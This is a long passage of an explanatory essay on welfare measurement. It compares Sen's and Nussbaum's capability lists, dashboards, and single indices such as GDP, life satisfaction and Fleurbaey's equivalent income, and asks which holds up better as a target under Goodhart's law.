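# Separate measures of human goods or a single welfare number: which holds up better when it is optimised

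## The measures compared, and what happens when a measure becomes a target

Welfare measures are statistics that governments, international bodies and researchers use to compare how well people live across countries, years and social groups. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. Some economists would replace it with another single figure, such as average life satisfaction reported in surveys. Others object to any single figure. The capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture, measures how people fare on several distinct goods, including health, schooling, shelter and participation in public life.

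Most of that dispute has been about accuracy, but measures are also used as targets. Governments set goals with them, firms base bonuses on them, and engineers train machines to raise them. A statistic that tracked something valuable for decades can stop tracking it once people try to improve the number. Whether several separate measures hold up better than one under these conditions is an open question. There is also an objection that the two approaches may not differ at all, because anyone who chooses between more health and more schooling seems to have decided how much of one is worth giving up for the other, whether or not the statistics combine them.

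### Functionings and capabilities

In Sen's vocabulary, a functioning is something a person does or is. Examples in Robeyns's *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017) include being well-nourished, being educated, travelling, voting and caring for a child. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not she takes it up. Someone who never travels still has the capability to travel if she could go when she wanted to.

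*The Standard of Living*, Sen's 1985 Tanner Lectures, gives the standard illustration of the difference between functionings and capabilities. Two people are starving to the same degree, one because she is very poor and has no food, the other because he is fasting for religious reasons. Their functionings match as far as nourishment goes, but their capabilities are far apart because only the man who is fasting could choose to eat.

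Opportunities are harder to observe than achievements, and most statistics record functionings. Sen thought it largely right to concentrate on functionings when judging living standards. Robeyns treats "functioning" and "capability" as neutral terms, so suffering from a painful illness counts as a functioning, and so does belonging to a criminal network. Someone therefore has to decide which functionings are worth having and which data to collect on them. The coverage of a measure, or a set of measures, is how much of what matters it includes. A list of separate goods can have poor coverage, just as a single number can.

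### One number, an index, a dashboard

A single measure, or scalar, is one number that ranks all states of affairs. GDP and average life satisfaction are both single measures, and an official who has either figure for any two countries can put them in order. A composite index is a single measure that statisticians calculate from several separate indicators by a stated formula. A familiar example is the UN Development Programme's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one figure that ranks countries as completely as GDP does.

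Any single welfare number requires commensuration, which means putting different goods on one scale. Sen recounts how the mathematician Joseph Louis Lagrange, working on French food statistics in the eighteenth century, converted vegetable foods into units of wheat, all meat into beef and all drinks into wine. GDP uses market prices as its common scale.

A dashboard is a set of indicators reported side by side, with no formula to combine them. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General, proposes one with 31 indicators. A dashboard is not yet a decision rule, so it is not quite the rival to GDP that people often describe. If literacy rose over ten years while child health got worse, the dashboard would show both changes but not whether people were better off overall. Sen points out that a bare list of goods still yields some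 rankings, wherever one good improves and none declines. This is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. Sen is not troubled by the gaps, because comparisons between the very rich and the very poor are often clear without any weights. A minister dividing a budget has less room to accept them, because she has to spend the money even when her options are unranked.

A dashboard can therefore guide a choice only once someone has added something to it, such as a floor (a minimum level of a good that nobody may trade away for gains elsewhere) or a rule that forbids a loss on any indicator. Officials may also weight the indicators, or look at them all and use their judgement, in which case a good deal depends on the officials. Weights need not be exact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives an example of four views on which a unit of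 literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth of a unit of health. On all four, two units of health and one of literacy are better than one of health and two of literacy. But the views disagree when the choice is between three units of literacy and one of health. The literacy is better if a unit of it is worth a half, the options are equal at a third, and the health is better at a quarter or a fifth.

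The rate of exchange at the margin (economists call it the marginal rate of substitution) is how much of one good a chooser would give up for a little more of another at the point chosen. Someone who values a unit of literacy half as much as a unit of health would give up two units of literacy for one of health, and someone who values it a fifth as much would give up five.

### How output came to stand for progress

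GDP adds up the market value of the finished goods and services produced within a country's borders in a given period. It leaves out unpaid care at home, and the total is the same whoever gets the income. It includes the cost of rebuilding after a flood, with no deduction for the houses that the flood destroyed. These are not defects in a measure of production, but they become problems when GDP is used to measure something else. The temptation to use such figures that way is as old as national income statistics, which Sen traces to William Petty. Petty wrote *Political Arithmetick* around 1676 to show that the king's subjects were not as badly off as discontented men claimed. He thought their condition included safety and happiness, but he could estimate only their wealth.

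The American figures came out of the Great Depression. Senator Robert La Follette believed that federal spending would end it, but according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), the government did not collect enough information to decide where to spend the money. In 1932 his Senate Resolution 220 ordered a report on national income. The economist Simon Kuznets had full charge of the work, according to the acknowledgements in the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

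Kuznets warned, in his best-known sentence, that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from a figure for its national income. In passages that PRIME's *Origins of National Income* reproduces, he complained that users read their own notions of welfare into the figures, whatever the estimator had assumed. His examples of bad inferences were that a 30 per cent fall in national income means a corresponding fall in welfare, and that a nation with twice the income of another is "twice as well off".

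The warning had little effect. According to the High-Level Expert Group, a figure for the scale of economic activity slowly became a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for well-being, and today ministries use it to allocate resources, international organisations use it to group countries and the press uses it as shorthand for progress. Output was a reasonable choice of proxy. The same group credits growth with paying for schools and health systems and, indirectly, with longer lives and lower infant mortality. But the link is loose. Robeyns describes a study of Chilean households by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi (1997), who found that income in itself was not a significant determinant of shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition, and that its role depended heavily on other features of the person, household and region.

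Sen's comparison of China and India is a national version of the same complaint. He used gross national product (GNP), which is closely related to GDP. World Bank figures showed income per head growing by 5.0 per cent a year in China and 1.3 per cent in India between 1960 and 1982, with China 19 per cent ahead at the end. Those rates imply that China's income per head in 1960 was about 54 per cent of India's. (Sen's text has India 54 per cent *higher*, which looks like a slip, since the rates imply a lead of about 85 per cent.) But Kuznets had put China some 20 per cent ahead in 1958, so the figures could not all be right. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and over two-thirds of the Chinese could read, against about a third of Indians. Part of the problem with the GNP comparison is bad data rather than the concept itself. Still, Sen could use the separate figures to compare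 the countries, and could also take account of what China had done worse, such as the famine of 1959–61.

### Goodhart's law

A loose link between proxy and goal is a problem even when nobody acts on the proxy. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it stood for once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in the early 1970s, central banks in a number of countries tried to control inflation by targeting a quantity that had a stable relationship to it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this. But Goodhart later recalled, in *Goodhart's Law*, being struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the monetary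 aggregates the banks had targeted, although the same shocks had hit the others.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Her version is stronger, since Goodhart described only a tendency. How far the tendency goes depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and for how long people or machines push to raise the measure.

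*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy fails: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In its model, a regulator has a goal G but knows too little about it to act on it directly. The regulator can measure a proxy M, so it admits only those states of the world in which M reaches some threshold c. The question is what happens to G as c rises.

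Regressional failure affects every inexact measure. If M equals G plus a random error, then selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error, so G will on average fall short of M. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, then where M is 10, the expected value of G is 5. A government that gives a prize to the district with the highest surveyed life satisfaction will tend to reward one whose sample happened to be cheerful. The effect is mild in this simple case, because a higher M still goes with a higher expected G. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the severity depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, the paper finds only a very weak form of the law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the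 goal's, so that enormous errors occasionally occur, the correlation between M and G becomes negative among the top values of M, and selecting harder for M then makes G worse.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which its link to the goal was observed. A simplified formula can fit ordinary cases well because the terms it omits are small there, but those terms may dominate further out. The relationship may also change past some boundary, as the one between true and measured wind speed does when a gale is too strong for the instrument. Longer paid hours may go with better lives where work is scarce, but with exhaustion once a government has pushed the average to seventy hours a week. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this type of failure as harder to anticipate than noise, which a statistician can at least correct for using Bayes' rule.

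In causal failure, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, and this can happen even if the regulator understood the link perfectly. Well-schooled children tend to come from homes with many books. If a ministry posts books to every home, the number of books rises, but schooling may not improve. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in the general skill of taking tests. Two tests that used to correlate will then probably correlate less, and intense drilling can achieve less than moderate drilling.

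Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own aims. That party may know which metric the regulator will use and arrange to do well on it, or the regulator may create the problem by offering a reward. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Local officials whose promotion depends on the average weight of children at village clinics can raise it by keeping the thinnest children away. Campbell's law, which is closely related to Goodhart's, describes this situation: the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it was meant to monitor.

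*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this grouping, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that plain noise does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second point looks right as history, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original formulations. The grouping is still worth keeping here because the remedies differ. For example, a larger survey sample reduces noise but does not change how the village officials behave.

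### Describing welfare and surviving a target

Manheim and Garrabrant work with one proxy at a time. They say in a footnote that the use of multiple metrics "follows similar dynamics", without arguing the point further. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without combining them into one score, partly because several measures are much harder to game at once, a claim they take from a 2009 management article. They support this claim with examples from companies but do not test it. The two papers' claims are in tension, and neither paper establishes which is right.

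The measure that describes welfare better is not necessarily the one that holds up better when somebody maximises it. The monetary aggregates of the early 1970s were respectable indicators until central banks targeted them. A measure that describes welfare poorly can also hold up well as a target. The number of infants who die in their first year covers a small part of human welfare, but where births and deaths are registered honestly, a government has few ways to lower it except by keeping infants alive.

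## The case for keeping human goods separate

The capability approach began as Sen's answer, in *Equality of What?* (1979), to the question of what egalitarians should want people to have equal amounts of. One candidate was utility, meaning happiness or satisfied desire. Another was the "primary goods" by which the philosopher John Rawls judged people's advantage, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Sen thought that we misjudge how badly off some people are if we use either measure, and that combining them does not solve the problem. He was writing about evaluation and did not discuss what happens to a measure once somebody has a reason to inflate it. Some of his arguments carry over to optimisation better than others.

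### Income as a means

Suppose two people have the same income and one of them cannot walk. By the standard of primary goods they are equally well off, and Rawls's principle gives the disabled person nothing extra. Rawls defended this partly by warning that hard cases distract our moral perception by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity. Sen replied that leaving such cases out for fear of a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thought the problem went well beyond hard cases, since needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size. He called Rawls's focus on goods a kind of fetishism, because he thought goods matter for what they enable people to do, and people convert the same goods into functionings at very different rates.

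Sen's lectures on *The Standard of Living* give an example of two poor people in which the one with the higher income is worse off. He buys and eats more food, but he also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is the more undernourished of the two. Social customs also affect what people can do with their income. Adam Smith wrote about being able to appear in public without shame, which takes more expensive clothes in a rich society than in a poor one. Income and quality of life can also diverge for a whole class. Sen mentions that the death rate in Britain fell fairly steadily between 1780 and 1820, when the working class was getting hardly any richer. Between 1820 and 1840, when workers did seem to gain a little, the death rate stopped falling and began to rise.

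All of this counts against using income as the scale, but it does not yet show that there should be several scales. A statistician could keep income and correct it for differences in need, as people already do when they adjust household income for members' ages. Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, answers that direct data on nutrition are arguably more precise than calorie data corrected for pregnancy. She is probably right about nourishment, but someone could accept her point, measure every functioning directly, and then add the results into a single number.

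### Happiness and desire as the scale

Utility avoids the fetishism charge because it concerns what goods do for people. Sen's first objection is to maximising total utility. He imagines a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose, for example, that utility rises with the logarithm of income and that there are 90 units of income to divide between them. The total is then highest when the disabled man gets 30 and the pleasure-wizard gets 60. The disabled man both gets less utility from each unit of income and receives fewer units.

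This is the nearest Sen comes to an argument about optimisation. Nobody in the example cheats and the measure of utility is accurate, but maximising it still does damage, because money goes wherever it yields the most utility. But keeping goods separate would not prevent this. A ministry that maximised the number of literate people would also neglect the children who are expensive to teach. The problem is adding up across people, which can be done with one good as easily as with several.

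Sen's other objection to utility bears more directly on the choice of scale. He changes the example so that the disabled man is as happy as anyone else, perhaps because of a jolly disposition or low aspirations. Equalising utility now gives the man nothing for his disability. Sen argues that if we still think the man has a claim to help, it must rest on something other than utility or primary goods, and proposes that it rests on his inability to move about.

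In *The Standard of Living*, Sen writes of the battered slave, the hopeless destitute and the tamed housewife, who "may have the courage to desire little". People scale down what they want to fit what they can get, and philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. If hardship lowers people's desires, a measure of satisfied desire will understate deprivation, most of all for those in the worst circumstances. That is a much bigger problem than an error that affected everyone alike.

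Sen distinguishes being content from judging one's life to be good. This is his reply to the worry about paternalism, since an outsider seems to be overruling people who say they are content. Someone can say that she still values what she lacks and has learnt to be happy without it. An observer who respects her should go by her evaluation, which may be less favourable than her mood. Sen still counts happiness among the things that make a life go well and treats desire as useful evidence of what people value, but he denies that either can serve as the whole measure.

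Adaptation matters more once satisfaction becomes a target. A government can raise reported satisfaction by improving people's circumstances or by lowering their hopes. Sen mentions religion, political propaganda and cultural pressure as things that can make deprived people content. He offers them as reasons to distrust reported satisfaction and never discusses a ruler who uses them on purpose. But an official whose career depended on average life satisfaction would have a motive to use them, and propaganda may well cost less than clinics. This is probably the best link between Sen's philosophy and the problem of gaming. How far an official could raise satisfaction this way depends on how much people adapt, which is an empirical question.

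Sen also doubted that utility is one thing. In *Plural Utility* (1981), he proposed treating it as a vector, that is, a list of separate quantities. In a passage from the paper quoted by Alkire, Sen asks how anyone could sum the intensities of the desires for an ice cream, for freedom from a headache and for writing the most beautiful sonnet ever written. If he is right, a single happiness score already contains weights that somebody chose, or that each respondent improvised while filling in the survey.

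### Who chooses the list and the weights

Measuring human goods separately requires a list of them, and Sen has always declined to supply a permanent one. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he warns against building a "mausoleum" for a fixed and final list that would serve every purpose. He argues that assessing poverty and assessing human rights are different tasks, and that public discussion has to select and weigh the relevant capabilities for each. A list fixed in advance could not reflect what people later learn about their society.

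Sen does not object to weights as such. In *Equality of What?* he already called the indexing of capabilities a serious problem, and suggested that culture-dependent conventions about relative importance would have to supplement whatever ranking people's shared preferences allow. He later cited a British example of how researchers might find these conventions. For *Poor Britain* (1985), Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley used extensive questionnaires to ask people what nobody in the country should have to go without, and the answers were fairly uniform. About a seventh of the population was living below the minimum that the public had set.

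Writers who follow Sen disagree about how much adding up he allows. Chamberlain (2021), in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being*, reads both Sen and Nussbaum strictly, as holding that different kinds of capability cannot in general be traded off to rank every pair of options. He calls measures that do this "off-target" because there is good reason to think they measure something else, though he accepts that they can be useful as rough guides. Alkire, who helped to design the multidimensional poverty index, is more permissive. She agrees that functionings are incommensurable, but by this she means that they have no permanent weights. An evaluator can still choose weights for a particular exercise and defend them as value judgements. Robeyns leaves room for both positions by requiring every capability theory to accept that there are several ultimate values, while making the weighing of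 dimensions optional.

Sen seems closer to Alkire. He wrote that the passion for aggregation "makes good sense in many contexts" and is pointless in others. He treats the collection of functionings and capabilities as the primary view of the living standard, and the overall ranking as a secondary one. This is a weaker position than the claim that human goods must never share a scale. If an evaluator may choose weights for an exercise, officials who know the weights can respond to them for as long as the exercise lasts.

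### Nussbaum's thresholds

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum worked with Sen in Helsinki in the late 1980s and made the approach more definite. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she credits him with making capabilities central to thinking about justice, particularly justice between women and men. But she wanted something that a citizen could claim from a government, and she thought an open-ended invitation to public discussion was too weak for that.

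Nussbaum's list has ten entries. The first three are a life of normal length, bodily health and bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault. The next three are the use of the senses, imagination and thought (including education), emotional attachment, and practical reason, the ability to form and follow a plan of life. The last four are affiliation with other people, concern for other species, play, and control over one's political and material environment. She treats the list as open to revision and leaves each society to work out the details.

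Nussbaum's list differs from an ordinary set of indicators in two ways. First, each of the ten capabilities has a threshold, and a just society must bring every citizen above all ten. Second, the capabilities do not compensate for one another. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), her fullest early statement, Nussbaum insists that they are separate components and that nobody can meet the need for one by supplying more of another. If a state gives girls excellent schools but does little about violence in the home, the schools do not reduce what it owes them in protection from violence. Some governments cannot reach every threshold at once, and Nussbaum calls the resulting choices tragic.

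Because the thresholds apply to each person, they also deal with the pleasure-wizard problem. A minister cannot make up for a child who never learns to read by teaching two others who learn faster. But the thresholds are rigid, and Sen had already criticised a similar rigidity in the rule that always puts the worst-off person first. That rule ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 10 and 1, however much the better-off person loses. It also ignores how many people are affected, so the interests of one person can override those of a billion. The same objection applies to a strict threshold wherever lifting one more person above it is extremely expensive. It does not apply above the thresholds, since Nussbaum does not say how governments should trade goods off there.

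### Valuing in different ways

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes valuing as a whole pattern of feeling, deliberation and conduct, and argues that different things call for different patterns. People love their friends, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. Goods differ in kind when different ways of valuing them are appropriate. Someone who worked out how many tools a friendship was worth would be making a mistake whatever number he reached, because he would be treating a friend as something to use.

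Anderson's pluralism is more thoroughgoing than Sen's, and it creates a difficulty for anyone who designs targets. If respect is a way of treating people, it is not a quantity for a ministry to increase. A dashboard with an indicator for "close friendships" would keep friendship separate from income, but officials could still treat friendship in the wrong way by trying to manufacture it. Many of Anderson's reasons against putting all goods on one scale are also reasons against maximising some goods on scales of their own.

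In his 2024 article "Value Capture," C. Thi Nguyen defines the term as a process in which someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and the simplified versions take over that person's practical reasoning. For example, a man buys a step counter to improve his health and ends up caring about steps, or students who wanted to understand a subject come to want the grade.

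Value capture makes the failures described by Goodhart's law harder to correct. When a measure stops tracking its goal, usually somebody who still cares about the goal notices and the measure can be fixed. Under value capture, that person has come to care about the measure instead. If all the officials in an education ministry believe that test scores are the same thing as education, none of them will check whether the children can read a newspaper.

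It is less clear that several scores would protect them. Nguyen objects to simplification, and ten crude scores can replace ten subtle values as thoroughly as one score can. The most one can say for separation is that a person with ten scores and no formula for combining them still has to decide which matters most today, and needs values from somewhere else to do it. A single score would already define what counts as doing better. This seems a real advantage of separation, but it is an inference from Nguyen's account, and a busy official could lose it by adopting the first available weighting.

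### From evaluation to optimisation

These materials support a stronger argument than any they contain. Suppose a governor is responsible for schooling and health, and each has a score of 60 out of 100. Another point of schooling costs one million, and another point of health costs four million. If the national government rewards him for the average score, he will spend all new money on schools. He can raise the average further by closing clinics. Cutting health by five points frees twenty million, which buys twenty points of schooling and raises the average from 60 to 67.5.

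So far this is only a trade, and perhaps a bad one. It becomes gaming when the governor favours schooling because its score is easy to fake, for example by having teachers drill pupils for the test. Under an average, he can earn his whole reward from whichever indicator is easiest to inflate, at least until it reaches its maximum. If the government instead requires a score of at least 60 on every indicator and accepts no substitute, he also has to meet the health floor, and he may be unable to fake that score if honest doctors register the deaths. A set of floors is therefore roughly as hard to game as the indicator that is hardest to fake.

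Sen and Nussbaum each support part of this argument. Sen thinks losses should stay visible because the separate changes are interesting in themselves, and he does not suggest that officials might want to hide one. Nussbaum holds that, for goods below their thresholds, gains in a dimension that is easy to improve cannot make up for losses elsewhere. She bases this on what the government owes each citizen, and does not argue that the dimension that is easy to improve is often also easy to fake.

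The remaining part of the case, that nobody can exploit a formula that does not exist, is almost wholly inferred. Sen rejects permanent weights so that the public can decide what matters, not because officials could exploit them. No academic work seems to derive resistance to gaming from the capability approach. Thomas and Uminsky's advice to leave metrics uncombined comes from management practice. The argument that capabilities are safer to maximise than happiness, because they are options people can turn down, is about freedom and would apply equally if someone put all capabilities on one scale.

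Each part also depends on conditions that the philosophers had no reason to discuss. A visible loss restrains a governor only if someone with power over him notices it and cares. Without a formula for combining the measures, he benefits as well as his critics, because he can advertise whichever ones went up. If each of the 31 indicators on the High-Level Expert Group's dashboard were as likely to rise as to fall, about half would improve in a year when nothing really changed.

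A rule against any loss at all would remove that freedom, but it would be hard to apply. Suppose each of the 31 indicators has a one-in-ten chance of falling because of noise alone, independently of the others. Then a policy that does no harm has only about a 4 per cent chance of showing no apparent loss. A government would have to tolerate small falls, and someone would have to set the limit.

Floors have their own weakness when a government counts the people above them. Suppose the threshold is 100, and one household stands at 95 and another at 40. An official who wants to raise the count will help the first household, not the second, and may even take from the second to do it. Sen made much the same criticism of headcount measures of poverty in 1976. Nussbaum's principle doesn't justify the official's choice, since it requires everyone to reach the threshold. But governments fall short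 of that requirement and, in the meantime, usually report progress as a count of the people above the threshold.

### What indicators record

The argument so far relies on indicators that mostly record functionings rather than capabilities, and this is the position's weakest point. Hall (2019), in *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework*, uses university education as an example. Figures on how many people have degrees do not show how many could have had one, because many people who could go to university freely choose not to. To find out, one would need to know about early schooling, family income, mental health and other factors, and then judge their combined effect.

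Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, offers Gandhi's 1932 fast against both untouchability and separate electorates for untouchables as a political counterpart to Sen's fasting man. Alkire cites the opposite case from the commission that Sen led with Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. People may score highly on a functioning because a benevolent dictator has chosen it for them, and then the scores don't show their lack of freedom.

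In practice the gap is often wider still. As Alkire notes, researchers often use resources to stand in for functionings, so they ask whether a home has electricity, clean water or access to a clinic. The indicator is then two steps from the capability. Electricity suggests that children can study after dark, which in turn suggests that they have an opportunity to become educated. Sen's complaint about income also applies here, since families differ in how much studying they get out of having electricity.

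In December 2018, New Zealand's Treasury published a dashboard with twelve domains of current well-being, including health, housing, safety and time use, and named Sen's capability approach as one of its influences. Hall finds that freedom has no place of its own in the design. He allows that the dashboard may still relate to capabilities, because officials can read the indicators as evidence of what people are able to do. But whether capability counts then depends on the officials. Those who care mainly about economic output can look at the same figures for chronic disease and see only a less productive workforce.

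Careful interpretation can reduce this problem when a measure only describes welfare, but when the measure is a target, officials can exploit it. Targets for achievements reward compulsion. A government that had to raise the share of graduates could make university compulsory, and would then report a rise in a functioning while taking away a choice. It could also improve the nutrition figures by force-feeding hunger strikers. A direct measure of opportunity is just as easy to abuse, because it rewards provision that exists mainly on paper. Officials could open clinics at hours when people can't attend, then attribute the low attendance to choice.

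The difference between capability and functioning matters more for some goods than for others. Very few people choose to starve or to lose a child, so death rates and severe malnutrition are good evidence about both. Wells remarks that it is unclear whether literacy is a capability or a functioning, and for most purposes it hardly matters, because almost everyone who can learn to read does. Functioning is weaker evidence of capability for goods that people reasonably turn down, such as degrees, paid work, religious practice and political activity. These are also the goods for which Sen's emphasis on freedom adds most to an ordinary list of achievements. So the capability approach is easiest to turn into targets where it differs least from a conventional list of basic needs.

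## The case for a single measure of welfare

Defenders of a single measure argue that anyone who has to choose between goods needs a view of how they add up, and that it is better to work this view out in public than to leave it to whoever controls the budget. Few of them claim that human life contains only one good. In *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), the economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that a dashboard with no overall number leaves officials to make one up for themselves, because consistent decisions imply a ranking. He wants to keep the dashboard alongside the number, which is not much use alone because people who learn that welfare has fallen will want to know why.

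Fleurbaey also wants the overall number to come before its components. Designers who start with a list of domains usually have no theory of how to combine them, so they use a convention such as the equal weights of the Human Development Index. Fleurbaey would start with a theory of what makes one society better off than another, derive an overall measure from it, and then split that measure into the components of a dashboard. An official can then trace a fall in the total to, say, worse health among the poor. The commission that Sen led with Stiglitz and Fitoussi left room for this approach, and he quotes its recommendation that statistical offices provide the data people need to aggregate across dimensions and construct different indexes.

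### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function combines the well-being of every member of a society into one number. Each person's well-being is itself a summary of many things, such as income, health and family life. The designer therefore makes ethical choices about both how to summarise one person's well-being and how to combine the well-being of different people.

For the second choice, Fleurbaey suggests the "equally distributed equivalent". This is the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual, unequal distribution if everyone had it. The formula is

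W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

where uᵢ is the well-being of person i, n is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the degree of aversion to inequality. Suppose a society has two members, whose well-being in money terms is 10,000 and 40,000. If ρ is 0, W is the plain average, 25,000. If ρ is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean and W is 20,000. If ρ is 2, W is 16,000, and as ρ rises further W approaches 10,000, the position of the worse-off person. At a ρ of 2, a small gain for the poorer person counts sixteen times as much as the same gain for the richer one. A function of this kind can favour people who do badly without always putting the worst-off person first, as the rule that Sen criticised does.

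Fleurbaey's main argument for the approach is a theorem that he associates with the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson. According to the theorem, a method of evaluation that counts every improvement in anyone's situation as an improvement for society must be based on a ranking of the distributions of individual situations. Any other method will sometimes treat an improvement in somebody's life as bad for society. For example, an index that values a unit of health at 1,000 euros falls when a woman gladly gives up 1,500 euros of income for one more unit.

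The theorem assumes that each person's situation already has an overall level of well-being, so it covers how to get from individuals' well-being to society's, but not how to combine several goods into one person's well-being. Sen's partial ordering also approves of every clear improvement, but it leaves some options unranked. The theorem is a problem mainly for people who want a complete ranking but not a welfare function.

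### One measure for each school of ethics

Fleurbaey doubts that a pluralist society could agree on a single function, and notes that GDP has not won agreement either. He instead proposes several single measures, one for each reasonable school of thought, each with its own dashboard, and he names four such schools.

Egalitarians would measure people's living conditions and judge society by the worst off, or at least give them extra weight. Utilitarians would add up subjective well-being. Libertarians would compare what people have with what their property entitles them to. The simplest version of this libertarian measure divides disposable income by market income. Someone who earns 100,000 and keeps 65,000 after tax scores 0.65, while someone who earns 20,000 and has 25,000 after benefits scores 1.25, so the high earner counts as worse off.

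Fleurbaey places the capability approach in the remaining school, meritocracy, and he objects to using that approach as the framework for everyone because it represents only one of the four schools. His measure for meritocracy replaces each person's well-being with the average among people who share the same circumstances, such as parental background and region. This is one way to estimate opportunities, which are hard to observe. If the daughters of farm labourers do badly on average, they probably had poor opportunities, whatever any one of them chose. But the measure does not count any difference within a group as unequal opportunity, even if the difference is due to luck or to a disability that the survey missed.

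Four official totals published side by side are a small dashboard. A government that cut benefits to fund tax cuts for high earners could announce that the libertarian measure had gone up, just as it could pick a favourable indicator from a list of 31. But each total in Fleurbaey's proposal has a fixed formula, so a government that has committed itself to the egalitarian measure cannot later decide that health counts for less.

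### Equivalent income

Fleurbaey suggests summing up a person's life by equivalent income, the income that, together with a reference level of everything else, she would find exactly as good as her actual situation. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example. Person A has an income of 50,000 euros and a health score of 70 out of 100, and person B has 40,000 euros and perfect health. Both would give up 1,000 euros for each extra point of health. A would therefore pay 30,000 euros to be perfectly healthy, so his equivalent income is 20,000 euros. B is already perfectly healthy and has an equivalent income of 40,000 euros, so B is better off despite earning less.

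A fixed price for health is not very realistic, since rich people will usually pay more for it than poor people. Fleurbaey's general formula allows for this by putting each good on a scale of its own before combining them. With income y on a logarithmic scale and life expectancy L as the only other good, it becomes

y* = y × exp[r × (L − L_ref)]

where y* is equivalent income, L_ref is the reference life expectancy and r is the weight of a year of life relative to log income. Take someone with an income of 20,000 and a life expectancy of 70, and let the reference be 80 and r be 0.05, so that a year of life is worth about 5 per cent of income. She is ten years short of the reference. Multiplying ten by 0.05 gives 0.5, and her equivalent income is 20,000 × exp(−0.5), or about 12,130. Someone who has only 15,000 but can expect to live to 80 is better off.

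The weights can differ between people. If the first woman cared more about a long life and had an r of 0.08, her equivalent income would be about 8,990, with nothing else changed. Letting the weights differ respects each person's own values, but it makes the choice of reference level important. Suppose a neighbour also has a life expectancy of 70, an income of 15,000 and an r of only 0.02. With a reference of 80, his equivalent income is about 12,280, so he counts as better off than she does. With a reference of 70, their equivalent incomes are their actual incomes, and she counts as better off. According to the JRC, a well-known finding from 2005, that trends in world inequality reverse once longer lives are counted, turned out to depend on the reference life expectancy. Fleurbaey recommends "good" or "normal" levels as references, but someone must still decide what counts as normal.

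Adding up within each life first shows whether the same people are badly off in several ways, an advantage that people who favour separate indicators tend to overlook. In the JRC's example, a second society has the same two incomes and health scores as the first, but the richer person is now also the healthier one. Average income is 45,000 and average health is 85 in both societies, so a dashboard of averages would be identical for both. The equivalent incomes are 20,000 and 40,000 in the first society, and 50,000 and 10,000 in the second. With ρ at 1, the equally distributed equivalent is about 28,300 in the first and 22,400 in the second. A dashboard could include an extra indicator for people who are deprived in several ways at once, but only if its designers saw the need for one.

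Equivalent income can also change how we judge real events. The JRC describes a study by Boarini and colleagues (2022) that adjusted income for unemployment and life expectancy in 28 OECD countries. Between 2008 and 2013, the countries' economies grew slightly, but the adjusted measure fell substantially.

How well the measure works as a target depends a good deal on how the welfare function combines people. In the logarithmic version, a year of life is worth 5 per cent of a person's equivalent income, whatever that income is. If a government maximised the plain average, an extra year for someone with 100,000 would count five times as much as one for someone with 20,000, so the government would have a reason to send doctors to rich districts. Using equivalent income but keeping the plain average would therefore reproduce one of the faults of GDP. With ρ at 1 the two years count equally, and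 with ρ at 2 the poorer person's year counts five times as much.

The weights are another weakness. Researchers estimate them from what people do in markets or from what they say in surveys about hypothetical choices. The JRC reports growing evidence that people have no settled preferences about unfamiliar trade-offs and form them while answering, so even the order of the questions can influence the result. This is a problem when the measure is only used to describe welfare, and a bigger one when money depends on the result, because whoever writes the questionnaire can change the index without changing anybody's life.

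### Life satisfaction

A simpler way to sum up a life is to ask the person living it. A British national survey asks people to answer, on a scale from 0 to 10, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* defends this question as the main measure for policy because it covers life as a whole, is easy to explain and doesn't presuppose what matters to people. Respondents weigh the different parts of their lives themselves, so no analyst has to choose the weights.

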